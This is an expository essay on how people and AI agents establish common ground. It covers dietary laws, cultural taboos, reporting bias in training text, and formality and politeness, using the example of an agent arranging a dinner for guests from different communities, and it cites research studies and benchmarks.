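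Knowing roughly what others know isn't enough to write well for them. In another of their studies, Krauss and Fussell had people describe abstract figures, either for their own later use or for somebody else, and then identify figures from written descriptions. People picked the right figure 86% of the time from their own descriptions, 60% from descriptions that others had written for someone else, and 49% from descriptions that others had written for themselves. Accuracy with other people's descriptions was therefore 11 percentage points higher when the writer had another reader in mind. The remaining gap of 26 points may not all be due to poor writing for others, because people reading their own descriptions may have remembered writing them.

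Gerrig and Littman, in *Disambiguation by community membership* (1990), asked how far people trust inferences based on community membership. Subjects took membership into account when judging possible interpretations, with or without time pressure. In the last experiment, judgments based on membership were equivalent to judgments based on certain knowledge, except when someone challenged them. For example, people would treat "She's a New Yorker, so she'll know it" like "I know she knows it" until someone asked whether she really did. An agent filling in a booking form doesn't normally get that kind of challenge.

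None of this proves that people compute common ground in Lewis's sense. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, argues that an experiment shows an effect of common ground only if it keeps the information the same and varies whether it is common. Kingsbury's study doesn't do this. A Bostonian can give longer directions to a man from Missouri just because he thinks the man doesn't know the city, without considering what the man thinks the Bostonian thinks. That simpler estimate would be enough for much of the dinner errand. The assistant needs to know what the guests eat, and only has to consider who knows that she knows it when she tries to interpret the user's silence.

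### Whether ordinary memory is enough

If people rely on shared bases, they need a way to find them. Clark and Marshall proposed that people keep a "reference diary", a log in memory of events they have taken part in with others, and search it for one at which the speaker, the hearer and the thing referred to were all present. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, think this requires too much of memory. It is unclear what would count as one entry, since a birthday party could be a single entry or one entry per present. And if Beth tells four friends that she is quitting her job, each of them would have to check that each of the others was listening and tag the memory accordingly, which people seem unlikely to do.

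Horton and Gerrig's alternative needs no special records. The person one is talking to acts as a cue that makes memories associated with that person easier to reach, quickly and without effort. Sometimes one of these memories comes to mind strongly enough that the speaker mentions it in the next sentence. When a woman mentions "Patrick" to a friend without explaining who he is, she does so because talking to that friend brought him to mind, not because she has checked that the friend knows him. Communities can also be cues, so talking to a fellow soldier makes "the base CO" an easy thing to say. People also search their memories deliberately, as when a caller says he is trying to think whether his friend ever met a particular man, but Horton and Gerrig regard such searches as an addition to the automatic process.

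An association does not prove that two people share something, so this view implies that speakers will make particular mistakes. Horton and Gerrig looked for them in ten-minute stretches of 40 recorded phone calls between friends or relatives. One caller announced a new child, Colby, and then asked, "Did I tell you that?", presumably because her friend was the sort of person she would have told. They found 12 clear errors about personal common ground, and in ten of these the speaker assumed too little, usually by repeating old news. They also found seven errors about communal common ground, and in five of these the speaker assumed too much. One woman mentioned "the X five hundred directories", and when her friend asked what they were, she replied, "how can you not know?"

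If that difference is real, it is a problem for the dinner, because unstated cultural constraints depend mostly on communal knowledge, where these speakers tended to overestimate what others knew. But there were only 19 errors, and they include only those that somebody remarked on. A listener who doesn't recognise a word may well let it pass. Horton and Gerrig acknowledge that they can't tell from phone calls which judgments were automatic. Their better evidence is an experiment in which speakers adapted more to their partners when each partner was paired with a different set of things to describe, which made the association easier to learn.

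The two views conflict less than they seem to. Lewis's definition sets out the conditions for something to be common ground, and people can meet those conditions without consciously checking them. Horton and Gerrig describe how people come to believe the conditions are met, which they usually do well and sometimes carelessly. Their account does explain one kind of failure better. A host who never thinks of pork fails because nothing about these guests brought it to mind, not because he searched a diary and found nothing.

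### Whether a chatbot can share a community

Clark doubts that chatbots can have much common ground with people. They have no childhoods or home towns, so he thinks them limited in personal common ground, and his encyclopedia article makes a further argument about the communal kind. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. People establish communal common ground by finding communities that they both belong to.
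2. This works because a person's general knowledge is organised by community, so that finding a shared one tells him what he can take for granted.
3. Chatbots don't belong to cultural communities. Nobody identifies one as a Lutheran, an IBM employee or a Red Sox fan.
4. So a chatbot's general knowledge is not organised by community.
5. The only community that an English-speaking chatbot shares with people is "English speakers", which leaves it very little communal common ground with anyone.

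Clark adds that a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can talk to a chatbot about quarks as she would to a colleague. He cites no test of the argument on language models.

His own example of the New Zealander is a reason to qualify the first premise. He and Ann don't share a nationality, but they have common ground about who knows what, since both can assume that she knows the price of petrol. Helping someone often requires no more common ground than that. The second premise fits the way people judge what New Yorkers or Columbia students know, but community membership doesn't explain every such judgment. One of Horton and Gerrig's callers checked whether her friend knew Applebee's, a restaurant chain, and people are unlikely to organize their memories around a community of "people who know Applebee's".

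The claim that chatbots belong to no community is hard to reconcile with the exception Clark makes for English. A chatbot didn't grow up speaking English and has never lived among English speakers, so it can count as one only by the test of shared expertise, because of what it can do with the language. By that test, a chatbot that handles quarks as a physicist would should count as a physicist, and the woman in his example can find out by asking it something difficult. Clark could reply that belonging takes more than expertise. He writes that someone who becomes an ophthalmologist joins a select group and expects others to treat her as an insider, and that skiers share the feel of cold wind on the face, which nobody gets from reading. Those are good reasons to deny that a chatbot is a skier, but they are equally good reasons to deny that it is an English speaker in the full sense, which would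 leave it with no community.

The weakest step is the inference that people who don't belong to a community have disorganised knowledge of it. Clark himself describes general knowledge as a mental encyclopedia with chapters for different communities. People also consult it for information about communities they never joined, so it has chapters on those too. A banqueting manager in Kuala Lumpur who is not a Muslim may know the rules of halal catering better than many of her guests, and her knowledge is organised by community because her work requires it.

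A computer program can have the same kind of structure. Hawkins and colleagues wrote one in which expectations about language have three levels:

P(Θ, θ, φ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) · P(φ | θ) · P(θ | Θ) · P(Θ)

D is what a partner has said so far, φ is how that partner uses words, θ is how the partner's community uses them, and Θ is how people in general use them. After talking to one red partner, the program has learned a lot about that partner, something about the red group, and very little about everyone else. The formula is the same whether or not the program is in the red group. The program needs information about who belongs to which group, which Hawkins and colleagues supplied directly.

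Nobody built a layer like θ into an ordinary language model by hand, so any such layer would have to come from training. The models that Miao and colleagues tested seem to have at least part of one, since they could name the user's country even when they answered in the wrong units. That mistake looks more like a failure to use knowledge about the country than a lack of it, and it is a different problem from the one Clark describes.

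His point about personal common ground also needs some adjustment for agents. He thinks people build it up mainly through conversation, and agents do take part in conversations. An exchange is a good shared basis while its text is in the agent's context and the user knows that it is. A problem arises if software later replaces the history with a summary. The user remembers telling the agent on Monday that one guest can't have shellfish, and he assumes the agent remembers too, because he hasn't been told that it no longer has that exchange.

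Belonging to a community gives a helper knowledge, and it gives other people a reason to rely on that knowledge without checking. A model of the community can supply the knowledge without giving people that reason. For the guest who keeps halal, the knowledge is what matters, because he can eat the dinner regardless of who booked it or how they learned the rule. The user also needs a reason to rely on the helper. If he doesn't mention food to an assistant who grew up in Kuala Lumpur, he has reason to think she will account for the guest's diet. An agent has no accent or home town for him to go by, so he can judge it only by what it has done for him before and what it tells him now. If he reads the line "halal restaurants only, because of the prayer note" in its plan, he and the agent have a basis for treating the rule as shared knowledge.

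## Dietary law and taboo as unspoken prohibitions

Some of a community's prohibitions are far easier for an outsider to look up than others. Jews, Muslims and Jains have written about their dietary rules for many centuries, and certifying bodies now publish the details for factories and caterers. Nobody publishes a code for the Chinese taboo against giving clocks as gifts, which people in Chinese families are more likely to learn from a relative who stops them buying one. An agent ordering a gift may therefore find only a few pages of travel advice, far less than it could consult when booking a dinner.

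### What the dietary laws require

Kashrut is Jewish dietary law, and food that satisfies it is kosher. *Kosher Food*, a primer from the Orthodox Jewish certifying agency OU Kosher, begins with the rules on species. A permitted mammal chews the cud and has cloven hooves, so cows and deer qualify but pigs do not. A permitted fish has fins and has scales that come off without damaging the skin, which excludes all shellfish. For birds, the Torah lists 24 forbidden kinds instead of giving a test, and people eat only birds that established tradition accepts as kosher.

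A steak from an ordinary butcher is not kosher, even though cattle are a kosher species, because the meat must also be slaughtered and prepared correctly. A trained slaughterer must cut the animal's windpipe and gullet with a perfectly smooth blade, an inspector must examine the organs for defects, and someone must then salt or broil the meat to draw out the blood.

Other rules forbid combinations of foods. Meat may not be cooked or eaten with milk. The rabbis extended this to eating the two at one meal or preparing them with the same utensils, so a kosher kitchen that handles both needs separate pots, plates and cutlery for each. The most common custom is to wait six hours after meat before eating dairy, so an agent planning the visitors' day would need to know that a beef lunch at one rules out a milky coffee at four. OK Kosher's *Kosher Basics* counts poultry as meat, along with soup and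 gravy made from it, so chicken in a cream sauce also breaks the rule.

Shoppers often can't tell from a label whether a product is kosher. Makers of hard cheese often curdle the milk with rennet from calves' stomachs. Emulsifiers can come from plants or animals, a single entry for "flavors" may cover fifty substances, and American rules don't require manufacturers to list the oils that keep bread from sticking to the pan. OU Kosher therefore advises people to buy only products that a reliable agency has endorsed. It explains that people didn't need this guidance when families and local shops made most food, because the community's rabbi supervised it and everybody knew him. Now factories hundreds of miles away make most food, and buyers rely on a printed symbol instead.

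Halal food is food that Islamic law permits. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for two United Nations agencies, published its advisory *General Guidelines for Use of the Term "Halal"* in 1997. The guidelines treat all food as lawful except for listed items, including pigs, dogs, animals that hunt with claws and fangs, birds of prey, frogs, blood and alcoholic drinks. Additives derived from any of these are also unlawful, so a dessert made with pig gelatin is forbidden even if it contains no visible meat. The way an animal is killed can also make its meat unlawful. The slaughterer should be a Muslim who knows the procedure and says "Bismillah" (in the name of Allah) immediately before killing each animal.

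Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's guidelines, halal food must not touch anything unlawful, but a factory may produce halal and non-halal food on separate lines, and a kitchen may switch to halal food after cleaning its equipment as Islamic rules require. The guidelines have no rule against mixing meat and milk, so a cheeseburger can be halal. Wine can't be halal even if it is kosher. The Commission accepts that schools of Islamic thought differ somewhat over which animals are lawful and how to slaughter them, and it leaves interpretation to the authorities of the importing country. Some Muslims eat meat slaughtered by Jews or Christians, citing a verse of the Quran, and would accept a kosher chicken.

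Jain dietary rules follow from ahimsa, the principle of not harming living things, and exclude meat, fish and eggs. Many Jains also refuse vegetables that grow underground, because harvesting them destroys the whole plant. According to study notes from the International School for Jain Studies, restaurants that offer a Jain menu leave out onion, garlic and potato, though dried turmeric, ginger and garlic are acceptable for their medicinal qualities. The notes also exclude processed cheese made with animal rennet, ice cream made with eggs and cereals made with honey. Gelatin would be excluded on the same principle, since it comes from animals.

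Dietary rules can also depend on the time of day and the date. During Ramadan, observant Muslims eat and drink nothing from dawn until sunset, while observant Jains eat only between sunrise and sunset. Suppose the user is hosting the dinner in Oslo in December, when the sun sets soon after three, and a Jain colleague from Mumbai is coming. Seven o'clock would suit a fasting Muslim but be hours too late for the Jain. The date can also affect which foods are acceptable. Katariya (2025), in *Vegetarianism and Veganism in Jainism*, describes avoiding greens, salt, root vegetables and oil during the eight-day festival of Paryushan, so a green salad, the usual fallback for a guest with restrictions, would be a poor choice then.

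### How many people keep the rules

Written rules describe full observance, but many people follow them only in part. In *Jaina Path of Ahimsa*, the sociologist Vilas Sangve describes Jains throughout India as strict vegetarians who never eat at night. Pew Research Center's *6 facts about Jains in India* (2021) summarises a survey in which 92% of Indian Jains called themselves vegetarian and 67% avoided root vegetables. Sangve's description is close to the survey result on meat, but a helper who relied on a list of rules would deny potatoes to the third of Jains who eat root vegetables.

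The gap is much wider among American Jews. Pew Research Center's *Jewish Americans in 2020* covered 4,718 adults, and Jewish Journal's *What the New Pew Study Tells Us* reports that 17% keep kosher. An agent that imposed full kashrut on every Jewish guest in the United States would therefore be wrong about five times out of six, even if it had guessed each guest's religion correctly.

Dietary rules can also cover more than the food a person eats, which a helper may not expect. Pew Research Center reports that 44% of Hindus in India are vegetarian and another 39% restrict meat in some other way. Only 36% of the vegetarian Hindus told Pew they would ever eat in a restaurant that serves both vegetarian and non-vegetarian food. A steakhouse with good vegetarian options would therefore not suit most of them, at least in India. An agent that filters restaurants by whether they have a vegetarian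 dish would miss this constraint, because it applies to the kitchen and the other food served there.

A wholly vegetarian restaurant is a better choice for a group with different dietary rules, since it serves no pork and avoids the question of how animals were slaughtered. It may still cook with wine, put onions in every dish and use cheese made with animal rennet. OU Kosher calls it a common misconception that vegetarian restaurants need no supervision, since baked goods, cheese, oil, dressings and equipment can all be non-kosher. For a single kosher guest, a certified meal ordered in advance and heated in its sealed double wrapping may be more practical. The primer recommends this for travellers, and it works in a non-kosher oven as long as nobody breaks the seal.

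### Yum-me's two lists

Yang, Hsieh and colleagues (2017) built *Yum-me*, a program that recommends meals to suit a person's nutritional needs and tastes. Users state their diet in a survey, so the program only has to know the diet's rules and apply them. For vegetarians and vegans, the researchers used a diet filter from the recipe service Yummly, and for kosher and halal users they wrote lists of ingredients to exclude.

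The kosher list consists of pork, rabbit, horse meat, bear, shellfish, shark, eel, octopus (singular and plural), frog and Moreton Bay bugs, which are Australian crustaceans. The halal list consists of pork, blood, blood sausage, blood pudding and alcohol under four names.

Take a cheeseburger made of minced beef, cheddar, a bun, onion and gherkin. None of these is on either list, so the dish passes both. The halal verdict may be right, depending on how the cow died and what curdled the cheese. The kosher verdict is wrong whatever the cook buys, because the fault is in the combination. Adding more ingredients to the list would not repair it. If D is the set of ingredients in a dish and X is the set of excluded ingredients, the program accepts the dish exactly when

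D ∩ X = ∅

that is, when the two sets have nothing in common. A kosher cook may serve a burger without cheese, and may serve cheddar in a bun, so a correct filter has to accept both. It can do so only if X contains no beef, no cheddar and no bun. But then it accepts all three together. The only way to keep out the cheeseburger is to ban beef or cheese altogether, which would be a false alarm on thousands of good recipes. The filter needs a rule about pairs.

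A roast chicken with lemon, garlic and olive oil also passes both lists. But kosher and halal status depend partly on an ingredient's history, such as how a chicken was slaughtered, which a recipe doesn't record. In Yum-me's defence, it suggests dishes for people to cook, and a user who keeps kosher will buy a kosher chicken. That defence doesn't work for the cheeseburger, or for an agent ordering from a restaurant, where somebody else has already bought the chicken.

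The lists could also fail if the recipe search matched words literally. "Alcohol" would not exclude chicken in white wine, "pork" would not exclude ham, and "blood" would wrongly exclude a salad with blood oranges. A search that matched ingredients by category would avoid these errors but still allow the cheeseburger.

### Reading labels, applying rules and judging recipes

By 2026 researchers were testing systems on halal food directly, but the tests measure different abilities, and their names can mislead. *HalalBench* (Arief, 2026) tests whether software can read the ingredients on a packet. Tiny print, curved jars and panels in several languages can make this difficult. A misreading can also go unnoticed. If the software reads "gelatin" as "Gelaton", it finds no match in its database and does not flag the ingredient.

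Arief ran four text-recognition engines on 36 real photographs from the halal-scanning app that he develops. He scored them by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the engine's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the true ingredients that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best engine scored 0.193 out of 1. On average, it correctly identified about a quarter of the ingredients it should have found, and only a sixth of its output was correct. All four engines scored zero on Japanese labels, though there were only two such photographs. Arief did not test language models that take images as input, but suggests them as a next step. His results are informative about lightweight text recognition on phones in poor conditions, but they don't show whether any model knows what halal means. An agent that gets ingredients as text from a shop's web page doesn't need to recognize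 text in photographs.

Once a program has a label's text, it has to work out which ingredient each phrase describes. One label in *Halal-NeSyNet* (Fauzan, Nursyifa and Surya, 2026) reads "bakery shortening (certified plant-based palm oil), emulsifier: E471". Manufacturers can make E471 from plant or animal fat. "Plant-based" describes only the shortening, and the label doesn't state the emulsifier's source, so the product is mushbooh, or doubtful. A program that only counts words can't tell this label from one where the emulsifier is the plant-based ingredient.

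Their system combines a small language model with a hand-written set of rules that reads each label one clause at a time. It sorted products into halal, non-halal and doubtful with 97.0% accuracy. An older method, gradient-boosted decision trees, reached 96.3% when given the same rule-based features, so the rules account for most of the accuracy. For a guest who keeps halal, being offered pork gelatin is much worse than having to check a harmless biscuit, but overall accuracy counts both errors equally. The full system called 5.2% of non-halal products halal, while decision trees using only the words on the label did so for 2.2%, despite being far less accurate overall.

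Fauzan and colleagues acknowledge that their high accuracy shows only that a system can follow one conservative written policy. Templates generated 91.3% of the 3,199 labels, the same rule engine produced both the correct answers and the features, and no certifying body audited the rules. On types of label absent from its training data, the system's average accuracy fell to 90.9% and varied widely between types.

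Of these tests, the one that comes closest to measuring what language models know is in the Jais Team's *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic. The team collected 601 well-known recipes from Arab countries and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them, which people then reviewed. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. One category covers religious compatibility, including whether a dish suits people who are fasting.

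The largest Jais 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 79.0% on the whole set, the highest of the open models tested. It was also best at identifying where a dish comes from, at 85.0%, but scored only 50.0% on religious compatibility. Gemma-3-27b-it, a smaller general-purpose model from Google, showed the opposite pattern, with 55.8% on origins and 82.6% on religious compatibility. Evidently, a model can be trained on a region's food without learning who may eat it. In terms of the four steps, Jais 2 was better at identifying the practice that a dish belongs to, while Gemma was better at identifying the rule.

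The religious category seems to have only 92 questions, since the published percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 92, but the contrast is still too large to be an accident of sampling. The quality of the questions is a bigger concern. Annotators agreed only moderately on whether the marked answers were correct, scoring 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The prompt for the model that wrote the questions covered ingredients, steps and techniques, and included no legal source. The cuisine test also left out closed models, so it can't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 know. Like the other two tests, it asks the system directly, whereas an agent booking dinner would have to consider whether a dish suits a fasting guest without being asked.

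### How taboos work

The English word "taboo" comes from Polynesia, and scholars have used it for anything from sacred objects to swearing. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that taboos protect the categories a community uses to keep its world in order. Her best-known example was the dietary law in Leviticus. She thought it banned pigs because they have cloven hooves but don't chew the cud, and so fit badly into the class of proper farm animals. She later regretted this reading of the Bible but still held that taboos protect a shared order.

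In *Forbidden Words* (2006), the linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge define taboo more plainly, as a ban on behaviour that affects everyday life. They trace taboos to behaviour that a community believes can cause discomfort, harm or injury, and they stress that nothing is taboo for all people, in all circumstances and at all times. By either definition, pork can be a taboo as well as a matter of law. The difference between law and taboo that matters to a helper is whether anyone has written down the details.

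A clock is a taboo gift in Chinese because the Mandarin for "to give a clock", *sòng zhōng*, sounds the same as a phrase for attending a dying parent and seeing to the burial. Douglas's theory would not help an agent predict this, since a clock is not a misfit in any category. Allan and Burridge describe how avoidance spreads from a forbidden subject to innocent words that resemble it. In English, for example, Americans say "rooster" because "cock" acquired another meaning, and "rabbit" displaced "coney", which once rhymed with "honey" and sounded too much like a word for the female genitals. An agent might work out this type of taboo from its knowledge of Chinese, if something prompted it to consider how the gift's name sounds.

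The number four poses a similar problem because it sounds like "death." In Mandarin, the two words are *sì* and *sǐ*, which differ only in tone, and Cantonese, Japanese and Korean have near or exact equivalents. Some buildings have no fourth floor. An agent that avoids giving a clock still breaks a taboo if it orders a set of four teacups, and some guests might also dislike a private dining room on the fourth floor.

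In some Aboriginal communities in Australia, people avoid saying the name of someone who has died, for months or years, and may also avoid pictures of the person. In parts of Central Australia, speakers use a substitute name such as Kumanjayi, including for living people who share the dead person's name. Suppose a man called David begins signing his emails "Kumanjayi" after a death in the community. If an agent tidying up the guest list changes his name back to "David" to match the address book, it removes the only cue to the taboo that it was going to get.

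Here too, the people affected can lift the ban. When the musician Geoffrey Gurrumul Yunupingu died in 2017, his family gave others permission to keep using his name and image. A helper who knew only the general rule would have left his name out of a tribute that his family wanted him to have.

### Whether text under-reports what people avoid

There is a good argument that language models should be worse at taboos than at most things:

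1. A model learns mainly from what people write.
2. People write about what is unusual or worth telling, and leave out what their readers take for granted.
3. Among people who keep a taboo, keeping it is normal. Nobody reports that she didn't give her uncle a clock.
4. If the taboo covers words as well as acts, people also avoid the words that would describe it.
5. So what members of a community write for one another contains few traces of its taboos, and a model should learn less about them than about weddings or recipes, which people describe at length.

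Researchers call the second step reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), where they counted how often ordinary and extraordinary events appear in a very large collection of text. They found people being murdered mentioned several times as often as people blinking. A program that used these counts to estimate how often events happen would wrongly conclude that murder is more common than blinking.

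The Indian survey may contain another example. According to Pew Research Center, 67% of Muslims in India say they avoid meat in some way, by refusing certain kinds or by abstaining on certain days. Yet 77% said that a person who eats pork can't be a Muslim. It seems likely that some respondents never eat pork but didn't think of this as a restriction, because they had never considered pork food. If people leave out a prohibition when an interviewer asks about it directly, they are unlikely to mention it in a restaurant review.

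The argument weakens at its last step, because models don't simply reproduce how often text mentions something. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), found that language models were better than raw counts at recognising ordinary events that people seldom mention, although the models also overestimated very rare ones. Models can also learn from what text leaves out. If Chinese lists of suggested presents hardly ever include clocks, a model writing in Chinese will seldom suggest one, even if the rule never appeared in its training data. This helps little when an agent works in English on a shop's English page, where clocks are common gifts.

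A more serious objection is that outsiders also write about a community's customs. Guides for tourists, exporters and newly posted managers tell outsiders what insiders never say, and they often cover gifts of clocks, the number four and Friday prayers. Australian broadcasters warn viewers that a programme may contain the images and voices of Aboriginal people who have died. Breaches also make the news. In 2015 Susan Kramer, a British transport minister, gave the mayor of Taipei a pocket watch. He joked to reporters that he might sell it for scrap, and papers around the world explained the taboo to millions of people who would otherwise never have heard of it.

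The argument therefore suggests that models' knowledge of taboos will be uneven rather than absent. They should know the famous prohibitions very well, because outsiders have often repeated them, and know much less about those of communities that few tourists or salesmen visit. CASA, Qiu and colleagues' benchmark containing the clock example, can therefore show when an agent fails to use a well-publicised rule, but an agent's success on such a rule is little evidence of how it handles obscure ones.

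Guides also tend to leave out how much a taboo matters. The Mandarin pun applies to clocks but not to watches, which are called *biǎo*, yet coverage of Kramer's gift of a watch treated it as the same blunder. Some Chinese people get around the taboo by handing the giver a coin, which turns the present into a purchase. A writer with half a page for all of China will probably just print "never give a clock." The next writer may copy the advice without checking whether younger people still care. If a model is trained on both guides, the advice will appear twice in the training data, with no sign that the second writer didn't check it.

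House prices give a rough idea of how strong one of these taboos is. In *Superstition in the Housing Market* (2014), Nicole Fortin, Andrew Hill and Jeff Huang studied sales around Vancouver. In neighbourhoods with an above-average share of Chinese residents, houses whose numbers ended in four sold for 2.2% less than comparable houses. The discount is significant, and it appeared without anyone having to mention death, but it is too small to suggest that buyers in general avoid the number at all costs. Some buyers there were not Chinese, and prices depend most on the buyers who mind least, so the average could hide a few people who would refuse the house at any discount. A guest who felt that strongly would be offended by the teacups, while another would be pleased to have them.

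Some of what an agent needs to know will never be in a guide. It can learn from public sources that certain communities avoid the names of the dead, but not which name a particular family is avoiding this month, because the family is careful not to write it down.

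## Register: choosing the right degree of formality

An agent that is unsure whether something is prohibited can usually avoid it. If it doesn't know whether a clock would offend as a gift, it can send tea instead. But it can't avoid choosing a register when it writes an invitation, because every sentence has some degree of formality. "Dear Datuk Ahmad, we would be honoured if you could join us" and "Hi Ahmad, dinner on Thursday?" make the same request, but each also shows the guest how the user sees their relationship.

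Some languages build the choice of formality into the grammar. According to *Beginning Japanese for Professionals*, a university textbook, every Japanese sentence is either formal or informal in style. Even "today is Saturday" can end in *da* (plain), *desu* (polite) or *de gozaimasu* (very polite), and a speaker can't avoid the choice by leaving the ending off. Korean verb endings mark the speaker's relationship with the hearer, and *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six styles, two of which are going out of use. In Javanese, much of the vocabulary changes with the register. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of language tests for Indonesia, gives the example of "me", which is *kula* in the formal register, which people use with parents, bosses and some strangers, and *aku* in the casual one, which they use with friends.

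Register differs from dialect, which depends on where a speaker comes from or which group they belong to. A woman from Glasgow keeps her accent when she turns from her sister to a judge, but she changes her register. Register also differs from tone, which is the attitude a message conveys, such as warmth or irritation. A very formal letter can express fury. Politeness is different again, because it means consideration for the other person. Friends can be considerate in casual language, and if one suddenly calls the other "Mr Hansen", it may be a snub.

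### Familiar and formal "you"

French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers choose a register whenever they say "you" to one person. Brown and Gilman, in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, call the familiar pronoun T and the polite one V, after the Latin *tu* and *vos*. They trace V to the fourth century, when people began to address the Roman emperor in the plural, perhaps because there were two emperors at the time. The habit spread to lesser authorities, and by the fourteenth century the choice of pronoun depended on power. Superiors said T and received V, as nobles did with commoners and parents with their children.

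That rule doesn't cover equals, and a different one gradually developed for them. People said T to those with whom they shared a family, a profession, a political party or another tie that made them like-minded, and V to everyone else. Brown and Gilman call this dimension solidarity. Unlike power, it is mutual, so both people use the same pronoun.

The rules conflict when a superior is close or an inferior is a stranger. The power rule calls for a man to say V to his elder brother and T to an unfamiliar waiter, and the solidarity rule calls for the reverse. Brown and Gilman argue that the power rule usually prevailed until well into the nineteenth century and that the solidarity rule has prevailed since. Their best evidence is a questionnaire they gave to foreign students in Boston in 1957 and 1958. For six relationships where the rules conflict, only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the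 German and 27% of the Italian had one person saying T and receiving V. The respondents were 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all men from professional families in large cities, so the figures may not apply to farms or factories of the time.

Power left one trace that matters to anyone who writes on another person's behalf. Two people who start with V may later switch to T, and the suggestion comes more gracefully from the elder, the richer or the employer. (Several French informants also said that mountaineers switch to T above a certain altitude.)

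### Adding up the weight of a request

English has only one "you", but its speakers still word things differently for a friend and a minister. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, looked for principles behind polite wording that would hold across languages. They begin from face, a person's public self-image. People want others to approve of them, which Brown and Levinson call positive face, and they want freedom from imposition, which they call negative face. A face-threatening act goes against one of these wants. Even an invitation does so mildly, since it lays claim to the guest's evening and makes him either accept or find an excuse. The heavier the threat, the more the speaker does to soften it:

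W_x = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R_x

W_x is the weight of act x. D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R_x is how much that kind of act imposes in the culture concerned.

Brown and Levinson did not assign numbers to these terms. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, scored distance and power from 0 to 3 and imposition from 1 to 3. She also scored speakers' politeness strategies from 1 to 9, with 1 for speaking bluntly, 4 for showing friendliness, 6 for showing deference or leaving the hearer a way out, and 9 for only hinting. The values below are invented but use her scales.

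| Message | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invite an old friend to dinner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invite the Datuk to dinner | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Ask the old friend to pay for everyone | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask an unfamiliar colleague for the guest list | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The old friend gets "Dinner Thursday at seven, don't be late." The Datuk gets "We would be honoured if you could join us on Thursday, should your schedule allow." The formula works for these two invitations, but it gives the last two messages the same weight, and no French speaker would word those alike. He would call the friend *tu* and the colleague *vous*, whatever the size of the favour. W can't determine the pronoun, because the pronoun depends on the relationship and W is a sum that also includes the size of the request.

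The formula also does not include a way to determine R. Asking a guest to bring his wife may be kind in one place and presumptuous in another, and an agent has to know which before it can calculate the sum.

Hoebe tested the formula on three radio plays by Tom Stoppard, comparing the predicted weight for each speaker in a scene with the average of the strategies the speaker used. The correlation was 0.85, but she had first multiplied both figures by the speaker's number of utterances, which by itself would make them rise and fall together. In further tests, the predictions were significantly off in scenes where a speaker had fewer than ten utterances. They were not significantly off in longer scenes, but there were few of those, and averaging hides variation in what a speaker does. A character who is blunt three times, hints three times and mixes friendliness with deference three times comes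 out as moderately polite. An invitation is a single short message, so the short scenes are a better guide to how well the formula would work for one.

### The objection from Japanese

A Japanese speaker telling someone that today is Saturday must choose between *da*, *desu* and *de gozaimasu*, even though the statement threatens nobody's face. In 1988 the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto used this example against Brown and Levinson's view that honorifics soften such threats, since honorifics would then be unnecessary where there is no threat. She concluded that they acknowledge rank, and that the basic social need in Japan is to keep one's proper place among others rather than to protect one's freedom of action. A year later, Sachiko Ide distinguished volition, the strategies a speaker chooses to be well received, from discernment (*wakimae*), conformity to what the situation calls for. She assigned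 honorifics to discernment. In an earlier paper, she and her colleagues had written that under discernment speakers "submit passively to the requirements of the system".

Some defenders of the formula answer that a superior's power adds weight to anything one says to him, even what day it is. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, finds this unconvincing because it doesn't explain what there is to soften. She argues that Japanese speakers also use honorifics strategically. In one of her examples, a woman interviewing a man she has known for years uses the formal style expected of an interview, but switches to the plain style just as she criticises him. The switch evokes their friendship when she might offend him. Pizziconi also shows that matching the form to the hearer's rank isn't always enough. A student can use a humble verb form to offer to write down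 the class's email addresses for a teacher. But "Shall I write an essay for you?" sounds wrong in the same form, even though the teacher's rank hasn't changed, because the form suits only acts that benefit the hearer.

Her examples show that speakers do more than submit, but they don't show that the formula is right. The interviewer's shift works only because both people know which style she was supposed to be using. A helper therefore has to get discernment right before strategy is useful, and most of its task is the discernment Ide describes. Pizziconi adds that usage is most stable when differences of power and distance are very large or very small, and varies most in between. Choosing a form for a Datuk one has never met may therefore be easier than choosing one for a colleague three years older.

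Some researchers now model both influences together. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* describes an experiment with an artificial language that separated how well a form worked from how often other people used it. In the baseline condition, speakers favoured the form that worked. This is weak evidence about Japanese, because the participants had not grown up being scolded for errors in the artificial language.

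### Informing, being kind and appearing kind

Brown and Levinson's formula indicates how cautious to be but doesn't predict which words a speaker will choose. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts the choice among a small set of words. Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. She thinks it deserves zero out of three hearts. She can inform him ("It was terrible") or be kind ("It was amazing"), but she can't do both. Yoon and colleagues propose that she also wants Bob to think well of her, and that this third goal produces remarks such as "It wasn't terrible".

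The model scores each possible utterance w, given the true quality s:

U(w) = ω_inf · ln P(s | w) + ω_soc · E[V(s) | w] + ω_pres · ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

Each ω is the weight that Ann gives to a goal. The first term is high if Bob, on hearing w, would guess the true quality. The second is the value to Bob of the quality he would infer, which is highest for "amazing" whatever the true quality. The third is high if w leads Bob to see in Ann the mixture of honesty and kindness, φ, that she would like him to see. C(w) penalizes longer utterances. Ann picks each utterance with probability proportional to exp(α · U(w)), so she usually chooses the best one, and more reliably as α grows.

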